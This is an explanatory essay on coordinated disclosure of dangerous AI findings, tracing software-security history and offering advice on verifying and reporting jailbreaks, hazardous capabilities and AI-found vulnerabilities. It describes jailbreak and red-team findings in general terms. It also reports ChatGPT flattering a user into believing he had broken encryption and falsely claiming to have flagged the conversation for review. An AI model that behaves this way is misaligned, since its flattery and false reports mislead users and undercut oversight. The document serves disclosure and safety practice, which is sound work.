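# Responsible disclosure of dangerous AI findings: whom to contact and why independent evaluators matter

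## Kinds of dangerous AI finding, and the rules inherited from software security

Responsible disclosure is the practice of reporting a dangerous technical problem to those who can fix it before telling everyone else. Security researchers and software companies worked the practice out over two decades of quarrelling, from the late 1980s to about 2010, and many of them now prefer the name coordinated disclosure. People who find dangerous things in AI systems, or with their help, have inherited its habits and its vocabulary. How well the inheritance fits depends on what they have found, which is usually one of three things:

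- A weakness in a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a technique that drew help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model.
- A hazardous capability or behaviour of a model. In spring 2026 a US government body tested how well DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, could solve hacking problems.
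- Dangerous knowledge produced with AI. An AI system might turn up an unknown hole in a widely used program, or a shortcut for breaking a cipher.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals or a filter on its answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Researchers use the word "flaw" for the wider class of things that can be wrong with an AI system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of some explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A flaw need not have harmed anyone yet, whereas an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation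 has happened in the real world.

Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the problem, then telling the public after a fix or an agreed time. The period of silence before the public is told is the embargo. If a case involves several companies, or one that does not answer, a third party called a coordinator can pass the report to everyone affected and manage the embargo.

### From secrecy to coordination

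In the early years of computing, people who found a security flaw in a program quietly told the vendor, the company that made it, and left the rest to the vendor. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the internet. Six days later, two of the responders wrote to the head of DARPA, the US military's research agency, recommending a standing team for such emergencies. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later as a prototype for similar teams elsewhere. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, is still the best-known coordinator.

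CERT soon became a clearing house for vulnerabilities. In *Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) describes how people reported vulnerabilities to CERT, which verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix existed. Because CERT waited for a fix before publishing, a vendor that produced none faced no publication, and keeping a vulnerability secret was easier than repairing it. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, or ran smear campaigns against those who did, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

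Full disclosure grew out of that frustration. Its followers published everything to everybody at once, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* recounts a Bugtraq post whose subject line was the title of a 1993 CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the poster for supplying the information "without a bunch of legal noise". Advocates said that system administrators could now check their own machines against methods the underground already used. Opponents said that the list armed attackers. According to Schneier, both were right, since vendors started to patch quickly and hackers read the list and wrote attack tools from it.

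In October 2000, CERT/CC stopped waiting for fixes and began publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability, and later if the fix required changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It refused to distribute exploits (working attack code) because, in its experience, they benefit few people and harm many. The later compromise also gives the vendor a limited time to act before publication.

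Schneier illustrated the dispute between the two camps by plotting the danger from a vulnerability against time. The danger is near zero while nobody knows about the vulnerability and rises as word spreads. It increases by orders of magnitude when somebody writes an automatic tool, because unskilled people can then attack too. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure". Advocates of secrecy try to shrink it by keeping the danger low, while advocates of publication try to get the patch issued sooner.

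Schneier favored publishing vulnerabilities but made exceptions. One that bears directly on AI is for vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, "that cannot be easily fixed" and whose exploitation would cause serious harm. Schneier was a strong advocate of openness, but the argument for it assumed that a patch would follow.

### Competing interests, and the trouble with "responsible"

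Vendors want time before a flaw is made public, and some of their reasons are good. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), security strategist Katie Moussouris points out that an update that fails in even 1% of tests could affect millions of customers. Vendors also have less respectable reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment.

People who discover a problem mostly want it fixed, and often want credit too. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how hackers of the 1990s became employable professionals, partly by publishing vulnerabilities openly. Schneier was tired of security firms that published vulnerabilities to sell their own products, but granted that a selfish motive does not make the information bad.

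Users want a patch that works and, until it arrives, enough warning to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Attackers benefit from details published before the patch and from delays in releasing it. They may also have found the flaw already, in which case an embargo keeps users unaware of a flaw that attackers can exploit.

Most vendors used "responsible disclosure" to mean telling the vendor and no one else until a patch came out. The name implied that disclosing a flaw any other way was irresponsible, and in 2010 two large companies criticized the term within days of each other. Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* recounts the dispute that preceded this criticism. That June, Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published attack code for a flaw in Windows XP five days after reporting it. Ormandy said the reason was that Microsoft would not commit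 to a date for a patch. Microsoft disputed this and said it had only asked for the rest of the week to decide.

Google's security team complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were invoking the principle to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws. It suggested a limit of 60 days for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Microsoft said in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that it was dropping the word "responsible" because the "endless debate" between the two camps was getting in the way of protecting customers.

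The researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who had long thought the term "responsible disclosure" loaded, was pleased with the new name. Dai Zovi told Computerworld that the old one had implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. The policy changed less than its name. Microsoft now accepted that details might come out before a patch if attacks were under way, but other researchers noticed that it set no deadline. The old term is still used in AI. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers would tell one another about significant risks.

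### An ordinary software case

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image file causes a photo viewer to run an attacker's code. The researcher privately sends the vendor a report listing the product, the version and the steps that trigger the fault. If the vendor is hard to reach, or the faulty component is part of several companies' products, the researcher can send the report to a coordinator instead.

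The vendor acknowledges the report and opens a case, and the vendor and reporter try to agree on a timetable. The vendor's analysts then try to reproduce the fault. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure) calls this step validation, and warns that some reports leave out too much for anyone to reproduce the fault, while others describe problems the vendor already knows about. Reports that pass validation join a queue, because the engineers seldom have time to work on them all at once.

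The next step is to write and test a fix. For a simple fault, such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the memory set aside for it, Microsoft says the security testing is very quick. Checking that the fix breaks nothing else takes longer. Microsoft often shows the proposed fix to the finder, who may spot a way around it.

On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch, and the vendor, finder and coordinator publish advisories that describe the fault, list the affected versions and explain what users should do. Whoever runs the software still has to install the patch. If attacks begin before that day, everyone involved works faster. For cases where the vendor never answers, Microsoft advised finders to try an advisory with limited details, some workarounds and no attack code before publishing everything.

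CERT/CC reduces all this to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what should I do in response to this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The case is over when no participant has anything left to do or anyone left to tell.

The procedure assumes that someone owns the faulty software and can fix it, that an analyst can reproduce the fault by repeating the steps, and that the people who run the software could be harmed by the fault, so they have good reason to install the fix. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI findings.

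### What changes with AI

A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by rewriting the lines of code that cause it, but a jailbreak can't be traced to particular lines. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that repairing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. It adds that software also has problems that can't be patched, which defenders manage by blocking known attacks and making new ones harder to carry out.

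Two government tests of OpenAI products, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, show how remedies can differ. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. These were close to ordinary software faults, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen weaknesses. The remedies included changes to the product, the enforcement of usage policy, and the training of classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous material.

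People disagree about how much the missing patch matters in practice. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave contest this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are closer than they look, because a developer can probably block a reported jailbreak and its near relatives fairly fast, but the model's general susceptibility is harder to remove. Research by one of the same two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Patching one of these helps, but it does not bring Schneier's curve down the way a software patch does. This difficulty mainly affects safeguard weaknesses, and hazardous behaviours that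 arise from a model's training.

Safeguard weaknesses also make it harder to apply the distinction CERT/CC drew in 2000 between describing a vulnerability and distributing an exploit. Turning a description of a software vulnerability into working code takes skill. But a jailbreak is often just text, so if a description is exact enough for the developer to reproduce the problem, a stranger can paste it in.

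One finding can also affect many developers. Longpre and colleagues point out that a jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's, and that recipients of reports do not share them by default, so the discoverer has to notify each company separately. The same problem arose in software security long before AI. In October 2001, a research group in Oulu, Finland, found a fault in the handling of a common network protocol. It affected so many products that the group decided not to publish. CERT took over the coordination and, according to Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram, attributed the long delay to the large number of vendors.

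CERT could draw up a list of vendors, but with AI it may be impossible to say who belongs on it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a case involving classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. CERT/CC had published a note warning that deliberately altered inputs can fool every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model through many small corrections. It then had to work out whom to notify. The inventors of the method could write another paper, but that would not fix models already in use, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's product contains such a model.

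Shared weaknesses like these are mainly a problem with safeguards. Capabilities spread differently. If one model can do something hazardous, competing models of similar strength probably can too, even if no one has tested them.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers set by training that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall those copies. Old software also stays unpatched, but mostly on the machines of people the patch would protect. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it doesn't want better safeguards, and can retrain the copy to remove the ones it has.

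This matters for capabilities as well as safeguards, as the test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that CAISI set the model 285 hacking challenges and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If that gap holds, a hazardous skill that first appears in a closed model, where the developer can still restrict access, will be in a freely downloadable model within a year.

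Repairs are easier to distribute for models that developers keep on their own servers than for desktop software, because the developer changes the model once and every user has the change. But Cattell and colleagues note that users usually cannot see which version they are talking to, and that the problem no longer reproduces after a repair, so an outsider may struggle to prove that it ever existed. Missing details also make faults harder for developers to find. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user came through the website, a programming interface or somebody else's product.

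Outputs also vary from run to run. A software exploit can be unreliable, but the program stays vulnerable between attempts. Models, as Cattell and colleagues put it, lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and everybody expects them to make some mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. A report that it let one bad message through is nearly useless, and even thousands of such messages may change little, but a report that describes an easy method for getting any message through is valuable. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable to a developer even once. For cases in between, a claim about a safeguard or a capability has to include how often the result occurred, in how many attempts and under what settings. Dangerous knowledge doesn't have this complication, because a hole in a web server is just as real if an AI system needed a thousand attempts to find it.

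Dangerous capabilities differ most from software flaws. Skill at finding security holes in code helps both defenders and attackers, and a developer may have worked hard to produce it. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, so a dangerous skill that the developer intended is not a flaw under their definition. The broader definition in *FLARE-AI* can include such a skill, but only if, under some policy, the model should not have it or should not offer it to everyone. Someone who discovers a hazardous capability may therefore have no defect to report and no fix to wait for, which leaves an embargo that ends with the fix without a natural end. The developer can restrict access, add safeguards or hold back a release, but these are decisions about acceptable risk more than repairs. By contrast, hazardous behaviour, such as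 deceiving users or acting against instructions, is a malfunction by anyone's definition.

Dangerous knowledge produced with AI can fit the rules of software security better than any other kind of AI finding. When an AI system finds a hole in a photo viewer, the report goes to the viewer's maker, as it would for any other software flaw, and the AI developer has nothing to patch. A weakness in a cipher is harder to handle because thousands of products may use the same mathematics and the remedy may be a new standard. CERT/CC's 2000 policy already allowed extra time for such repairs. If the finding is a new way to make a toxin, there is no vendor to tell and no update can stop the method from working, so the only protection left is to control who learns it.

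## Confirming a finding without adding to the danger

For a short time, the discoverer of a dangerous finding is usually the only person who knows about it, so only they can control who else learns of it. They also don't yet know whether the finding is real. Checking often means doing the dangerous thing again, so it matters how, where and how often they do it.

### First steps

The discoverer should stop as soon as they have enough evidence to show the effect. Suppose someone has got past a model's refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The first lines of the answer prove that the safeguard failed. The rest would add little proof and would leave a possible recipe on the discoverer's laptop. A few lines can't show whether the full answer would have been correct, or any more useful than what other tools already offer, but specialists can find that out later under better conditions.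 Software researchers similarly prove that a fault lets an attacker run any program on a machine by using it to open the calculator, which is harmless.

Discoverers should test only on their own accounts and machines. For example, the discoverer of a security flaw in a photo viewer can confirm it on their own copy. If a chatbot starts showing another customer's messages, one message is enough evidence, and collecting more to show the scale of the leak would make it worse. AI agents need extra care because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent with internet access can extend a test to someone else's website without its user intending it, so it is safer to disconnect the agent from the internet before testing.

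The discoverer should take notes during the test, because the developer may change the model the next day and the notes may then be the best evidence left. Besides the model, version, access route and location that developers ask for, the notes should record the date, the settings (including whether memory or an extended-thinking mode was on) and the exact wording of every input, even those that failed.

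One success could be a fluke, so the discoverer should repeat the test in new conversations, with memory switched off, and count both successes and failures. A milder request that the same safeguard should block is often enough for these repeats. A run of failures doesn't quite disprove the finding. If an input works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An input that works one time in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but it will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

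By now the notes themselves may be dangerous. A reasonable place for them is an encrypted drive that doesn't sync to a cloud account, rather than a shared folder or workplace chat. It helps to keep the working input in a separate file from the description of what it does, because most people the discoverer talks to will need only the description. At this stage the discoverer should talk to very few people, ideally just one who can repeat the test.

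### Material that is illegal to possess

Some outputs are illegal to keep even as evidence, most clearly sexual imagery of children. In many countries, possessing it is a crime whether a camera or a model produced it. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a strict-liability case, which means the law can hold researchers responsible whatever they intended.

The usual advice about evidence is wrong when the output itself is illegal, because a screenshot is a new illegal copy. By attaching it to a report, the discoverer may be distributing illegal material, and the recipient may then possess it. Child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that reporting forms could spread such material by accident. Longpre's team surveyed 12 reporting systems, and only one, the AI Incident Database, offered any guidance on this.

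A discoverer should therefore never try to produce such material to test a suspicion. Anyone who comes across it by accident should stop without copying or forwarding anything, and describe the incident in words to the developer or a national child-protection hotline. Laws on what to do with the account or device differ between countries, so it is worth asking the hotline or a lawyer before touching either.

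### Why many findings are false

A harmless result can look dangerous for several reasons. A model can write fluent instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work, or describe the results of a test it never ran. Odd behaviour in a program may be deliberate. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that people often report things the documentation already describes. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a chatbot may agree that a harmless result is dangerous.

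In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, that he had broken the world's encryption. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the case day by day. On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. Within days the chatbot had credited him with a new kind of mathematics, which it called chronoarithmics, and it soon claimed that they had used it to crack modern cryptography. Brooks had not finished high school and did not understand the code ChatGPT gave him to run. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and the chatbot kept telling him he wasn't.

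On 15 May, at the chatbot's urging, Brooks sent the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions disclosure packages that the chatbot had written. He also messaged cryptography experts across North America on LinkedIn. Even if the discovery had been real, this would have been a poor way to report it, because it told strangers that a method for breaking encryption existed. One expert answered two days later, sent Brooks some puzzles to crack with the new method, and then stopped responding. The puzzles were a sensible test because anyone who can break a cipher can read messages that others have encrypted with it.

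The silence from everyone else started to weaken Brooks's certainty, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR. Google's chatbot Gemini removed the rest of it, but only on his second attempt. When Brooks first showed it the theory, Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the mathematics held up. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely such a framework was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". Brooks then spent half an hour passing each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that none of it was real. He sued OpenAI that November.

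*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Steven Adler, the researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of them and praised him as unique in 91%.

ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it was true. Anyone who wants a developer to know about a finding has to report it themselves.

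### Checking a discovery made with AI

A few months later, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, set out checks for people in Brooks's position. It starts with warning signs: the conversation has gone on for more than eight turns, or memory is on; the subject is physics, mathematics, AI, cryptography or consciousness, and the user has never published peer-reviewed work in it; there is a lot of new terminology; and the model has told the user they aren't crazy, or has treated their doubts as evidence that the discovery is valid. Brooks's case fits nearly all of these signs.

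eggsyntax then gives three steps, of which the first is quick:

1. Show a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the idea, from a new account or with memory and personalisation off. Don't say whose work it is, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. Ask whether it is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and how likely it is that a model has fooled the author. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
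2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction with numbers in it, register the prediction publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. (eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics, which needs feedback of another kind.)
3. Write the shortest and simplest version possible, publish it with the evidence, and ask politely for comments.

The post warns against taking a critical answer back to the first model, which will probably explain the criticism away. Brooks did go back, and it worked out only because he kept returning to Gemini with ChatGPT's replies. His first attempt with Gemini also shows how much the wording matters. In a comment under the post, eggsyntax mentioned plans to drop Gemini from the recommended models because it flattered users too easily, even with the suggested prompt.

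Other readers disagreed with parts of the advice. One objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and preferred to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that people who had been fooled by a model would seize on any exception. Another reader thought it better to ask a model for earlier work on the same idea than to ask whether the idea is new, since models readily say that it is.

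These checks suit ideas that would be harmless if true, but a dangerous finding needs changes to all three steps. Uploading the full details to another company's model passes the finding to that company, so the discoverer can instead describe the claim without the details that make it work, or use a model that runs on a private computer. The experiment is easy to do safely for some findings. The discoverer can test a method of breaking a cipher by decrypting a stranger's test message, or test a software vulnerability by attacking their own copy of the program. For a new toxin, the experiment itself is dangerous, and only a specialist laboratory should consider it. The write-up goes privately to someone who can act on it, not onto the internet.

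eggsyntax also added a note for people who had mocked the whole idea of doing science with AI. An idea is valid or not because of its content, the note argues, so a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss it. Software maintainers have since had to work out what that means in practice.

### What happened at curl

curl used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. During 2025, people began sending it large numbers of reports that an AI had written and nobody had checked, describing flaws that did not exist. Programmers call this material slop. Stenberg tried several remedies, as LWN, a news site about free software, recounts. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users came back the next day under new names. Public shaming helped a little.

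In January 2026, Stenberg announced the end of the bounty. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* gives the figures from that announcement: seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours, and 20 since the start of the year. That was too many for a small team that has to read each one and try to reproduce it. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send rubbish.

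Even when curl was receiving AI slop reports, competent people could use AI tools to find real faults in it. Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*, counted 809 possible issues from two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15%, or roughly 120, were real problems, and the project fixed them.

The quality of the reports then improved. curl went back to taking reports through the platform HackerOne in March 2026, and by April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Stenberg said that more than one report was arriving a day. The bounty ended at around the time better models arrived, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. Maintainers of Firefox,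 the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better models were the main cause.

The commonest error now is to exaggerate. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs for flaws and that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

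| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But in September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. curl's team confirmed it within hours.

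So maintainers have to take these reports seriously but can't keep up with them. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post suspected flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them, while more serious reports stay private. Stenberg accepts that posting flaws publicly gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

According to Stenberg's guide for reporters, the first paragraph of a report should be a short explanation, written by a human, of the problem and the harm it causes. Any discoverer can use this as a test, including one who has found a flaw in an AI model. People who can't write that paragraph don't yet understand their own finding and, in Stenberg's words, "have homework to do". Stenberg also asks for a reproducer, a script that the maintainers can run to see the fault.

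### A real flaw found by a beginner

In November 2026 Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, tried to find a software vulnerability using two free AI models. It took six hours. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto asked Gemini for a target popular enough to matter but less closely studied than Linux. Otto chose WPIDE, a plugin that lets WordPress site administrators edit and run code on their servers. More than 40,000 sites use it. Otto installed a copy, opened its files on a laptop and searched for the terms the model suggested, at first without knowing what they meant.

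The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into sending the site a command the administrator never intended. WordPress guards against this with a nonce, a token that helps show a request came from the proper page, but WPIDE's token check could fail. Because the plugin's whole purpose is to run code, a forged command could let an outsider take over the server. Otto's technical account, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4 — CSRF Nonce Bypass Leading to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), traces the problem to an incomplete earlier patch. A third party validated the report 24 hours after Otto submitted it, and version 3.6.5 of the plugin fixed the flaw.

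Otto and Brooks were both amateurs who relied on a chatbot and reported something alarming in a field they had never worked in. A recipient who screened reports by credentials would have rejected both. But Otto's claim concerned a particular version of a particular program, and a stranger could test it within a day. Screening for claims that are this specific and testable is better than screening for credentials, because a recipient can no longer dismiss an outsider's report just for lack of expertise.

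### How far to trust a check

Even a good check leaves a lot of doubt when real findings are rare. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people report dangerous findings, and 5% of the findings are real. A check passes 90% of the real findings and mistakenly passes 10% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Pass the check | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Fail the check | 5 | 855 | 860 |

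Only 45 of the 140 reports that pass are real, or 32%. A discoverer whose finding passes is still more likely to be wrong than right, although the chance of being right has risen from one in twenty. The check is more informative when a report fails, since fewer than 1% of the 860 rejected reports are real. It also saves the specialists most of the work, but it rejects five real findings.

The result depends heavily on what share of the reports are real to begin with. If 15% were real, close to curl's recent rate, the same check would pass 135 real reports and 85 false ones, so a report that passed would probably be real.

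A second check helps too. Passing this check multiplies the odds that a finding is real by nine, because real findings pass nine times as often as false ones. If the odds start at 1 to 19, one pass raises them to 9 to 19, and a second raises them to 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. But the second pass multiplies the odds by nine again only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. When Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether he was deluded, he was repeating one check, so he learned almost nothing new from the later answers.

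## Why a single discoverer should not decide alone

A discoverer whose finding has survived its checks should not decide alone who else should know, even though nobody else knows the finding as well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why deciding alone goes wrong even when everyone means well. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing it could help others prepare defences, or help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

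The others' caution made no difference, because any member could release the secret and nobody could take it back. In such a situation, the person with the most favourable view of publishing decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest tends to be too high, and by more in larger groups.

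### How fast the risk grows

Suppose the true value of publishing is *V*, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each of *N* people estimates it with some random error, and publishes if their estimate is above zero. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. One person then keeps a harmful finding quiet with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them do so with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The probability that at least one person publishes is

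*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a person publishes only after overestimating *V* by more than one standard deviation. For one person, that happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes is 57.8% with five people and 82.2% with ten, even though none of them is reckless.

In a large enough group, a small risk from each member can add up to an unacceptable one. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead with an experiment, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, explains why a team built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch.

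People can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they publish. To bring the risk for ten people back down to 15.9%, each must publish only if their estimate is above about +1.12. If ten people have a finding that would be good to publish, with a true value of +1, at least one of them will still publish it 99.8% of the time. But a sole finder using the same threshold will publish it only 45% of the time, compared with 84% at a threshold of zero. The right amount of caution depends on how many others have the finding, which the discoverer usually doesn't know.

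These figures assume that people's errors are independent. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas say that real people are likely to have overlapping information, which makes the model far more complicated. Discoverers may have read the same papers or asked the same chatbot. If ten people all made the same error, they would behave like one person, and the risk would fall back to 15.9%. If half the variance of each error were common to all ten, the risk would be about 54%.

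So correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful, just as asking the same chatbot the same question again is a poor second check.

The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Real discoverers may want credit or payment, which makes publishing look better than it is. With that bias, even one person acting alone is likely to make the wrong decision.

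### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. One is for everyone who could publish to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But the finders may not know about one another, they may still disagree after talking, and sharing the information can itself cause the harm they fear.

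Another remedy is for each person to correct their own estimate, which they can do without contacting anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because winning suggests they overestimated it. Similarly, a discoverer can reason that their decision matters only if everyone else who found the same thing kept quiet, and that those people may have seen a problem the discoverer missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when publication is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for its estimated value rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

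*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, extends this reasoning to the case where everyone decides to stay silent. The others' silence would then no longer be evidence, and each person would again have reason to trust their own judgement. The post's solution is for people with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, at random. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the right frequency is about 15%. If all 15 followed their impressions, at least one would publish a harmful finding 98.7% of the time. Randomising cuts that to about 43%, but leaves a useful finding unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same people would be wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the post recommends collaborating instead.

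The third remedy is deference. Discoverers can still believe that publication is right but leave the decision to a group, a rule or another person. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". They point out that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the extra risk that comes from having many discoverers, though they prefer existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

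The rules for making the decision have very different error rates. In this table, five people have independent errors of the same size as before:

| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful finding (true value −1) | Chance of publishing a useful finding (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Any one of the five | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |
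| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

More expertise helps, as does having more evaluators. A single specialist whose errors are half as large would publish the harmful finding only 2.3% of the time.

A discoverer who reports to specialists applies all three remedies. The discoverer can discuss the details with a few people in confidence, without releasing the finding. Specialists who have assessed many earlier reports can correct an estimate that the discoverer based on a single case. And by agreeing to wait for their assessment, the discoverer gives up the power to decide alone. If several people report the same finding, the specialists also have a better idea of *N* than any of the finders.

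### How true information does harm

An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom's typology is long, but three of its categories matter most to a discoverer:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The exact text of a jailbreak belongs here.
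- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can make it likelier that others will succeed in copying it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless ways to do harm and doesn't know which are worth trying, so a warning about the best one saves a lot of searching.

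A discoverer can easily overlook the idea hazard and feel that it is safe to talk as long as the details are kept back. AI has made this mistake more serious. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a security flaw from only a rough notion of what it concerned. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public patch. A discoverer who posts "serious hole in this product, details next month" may already have given away the most useful part.

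Attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a more serious example, in which American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

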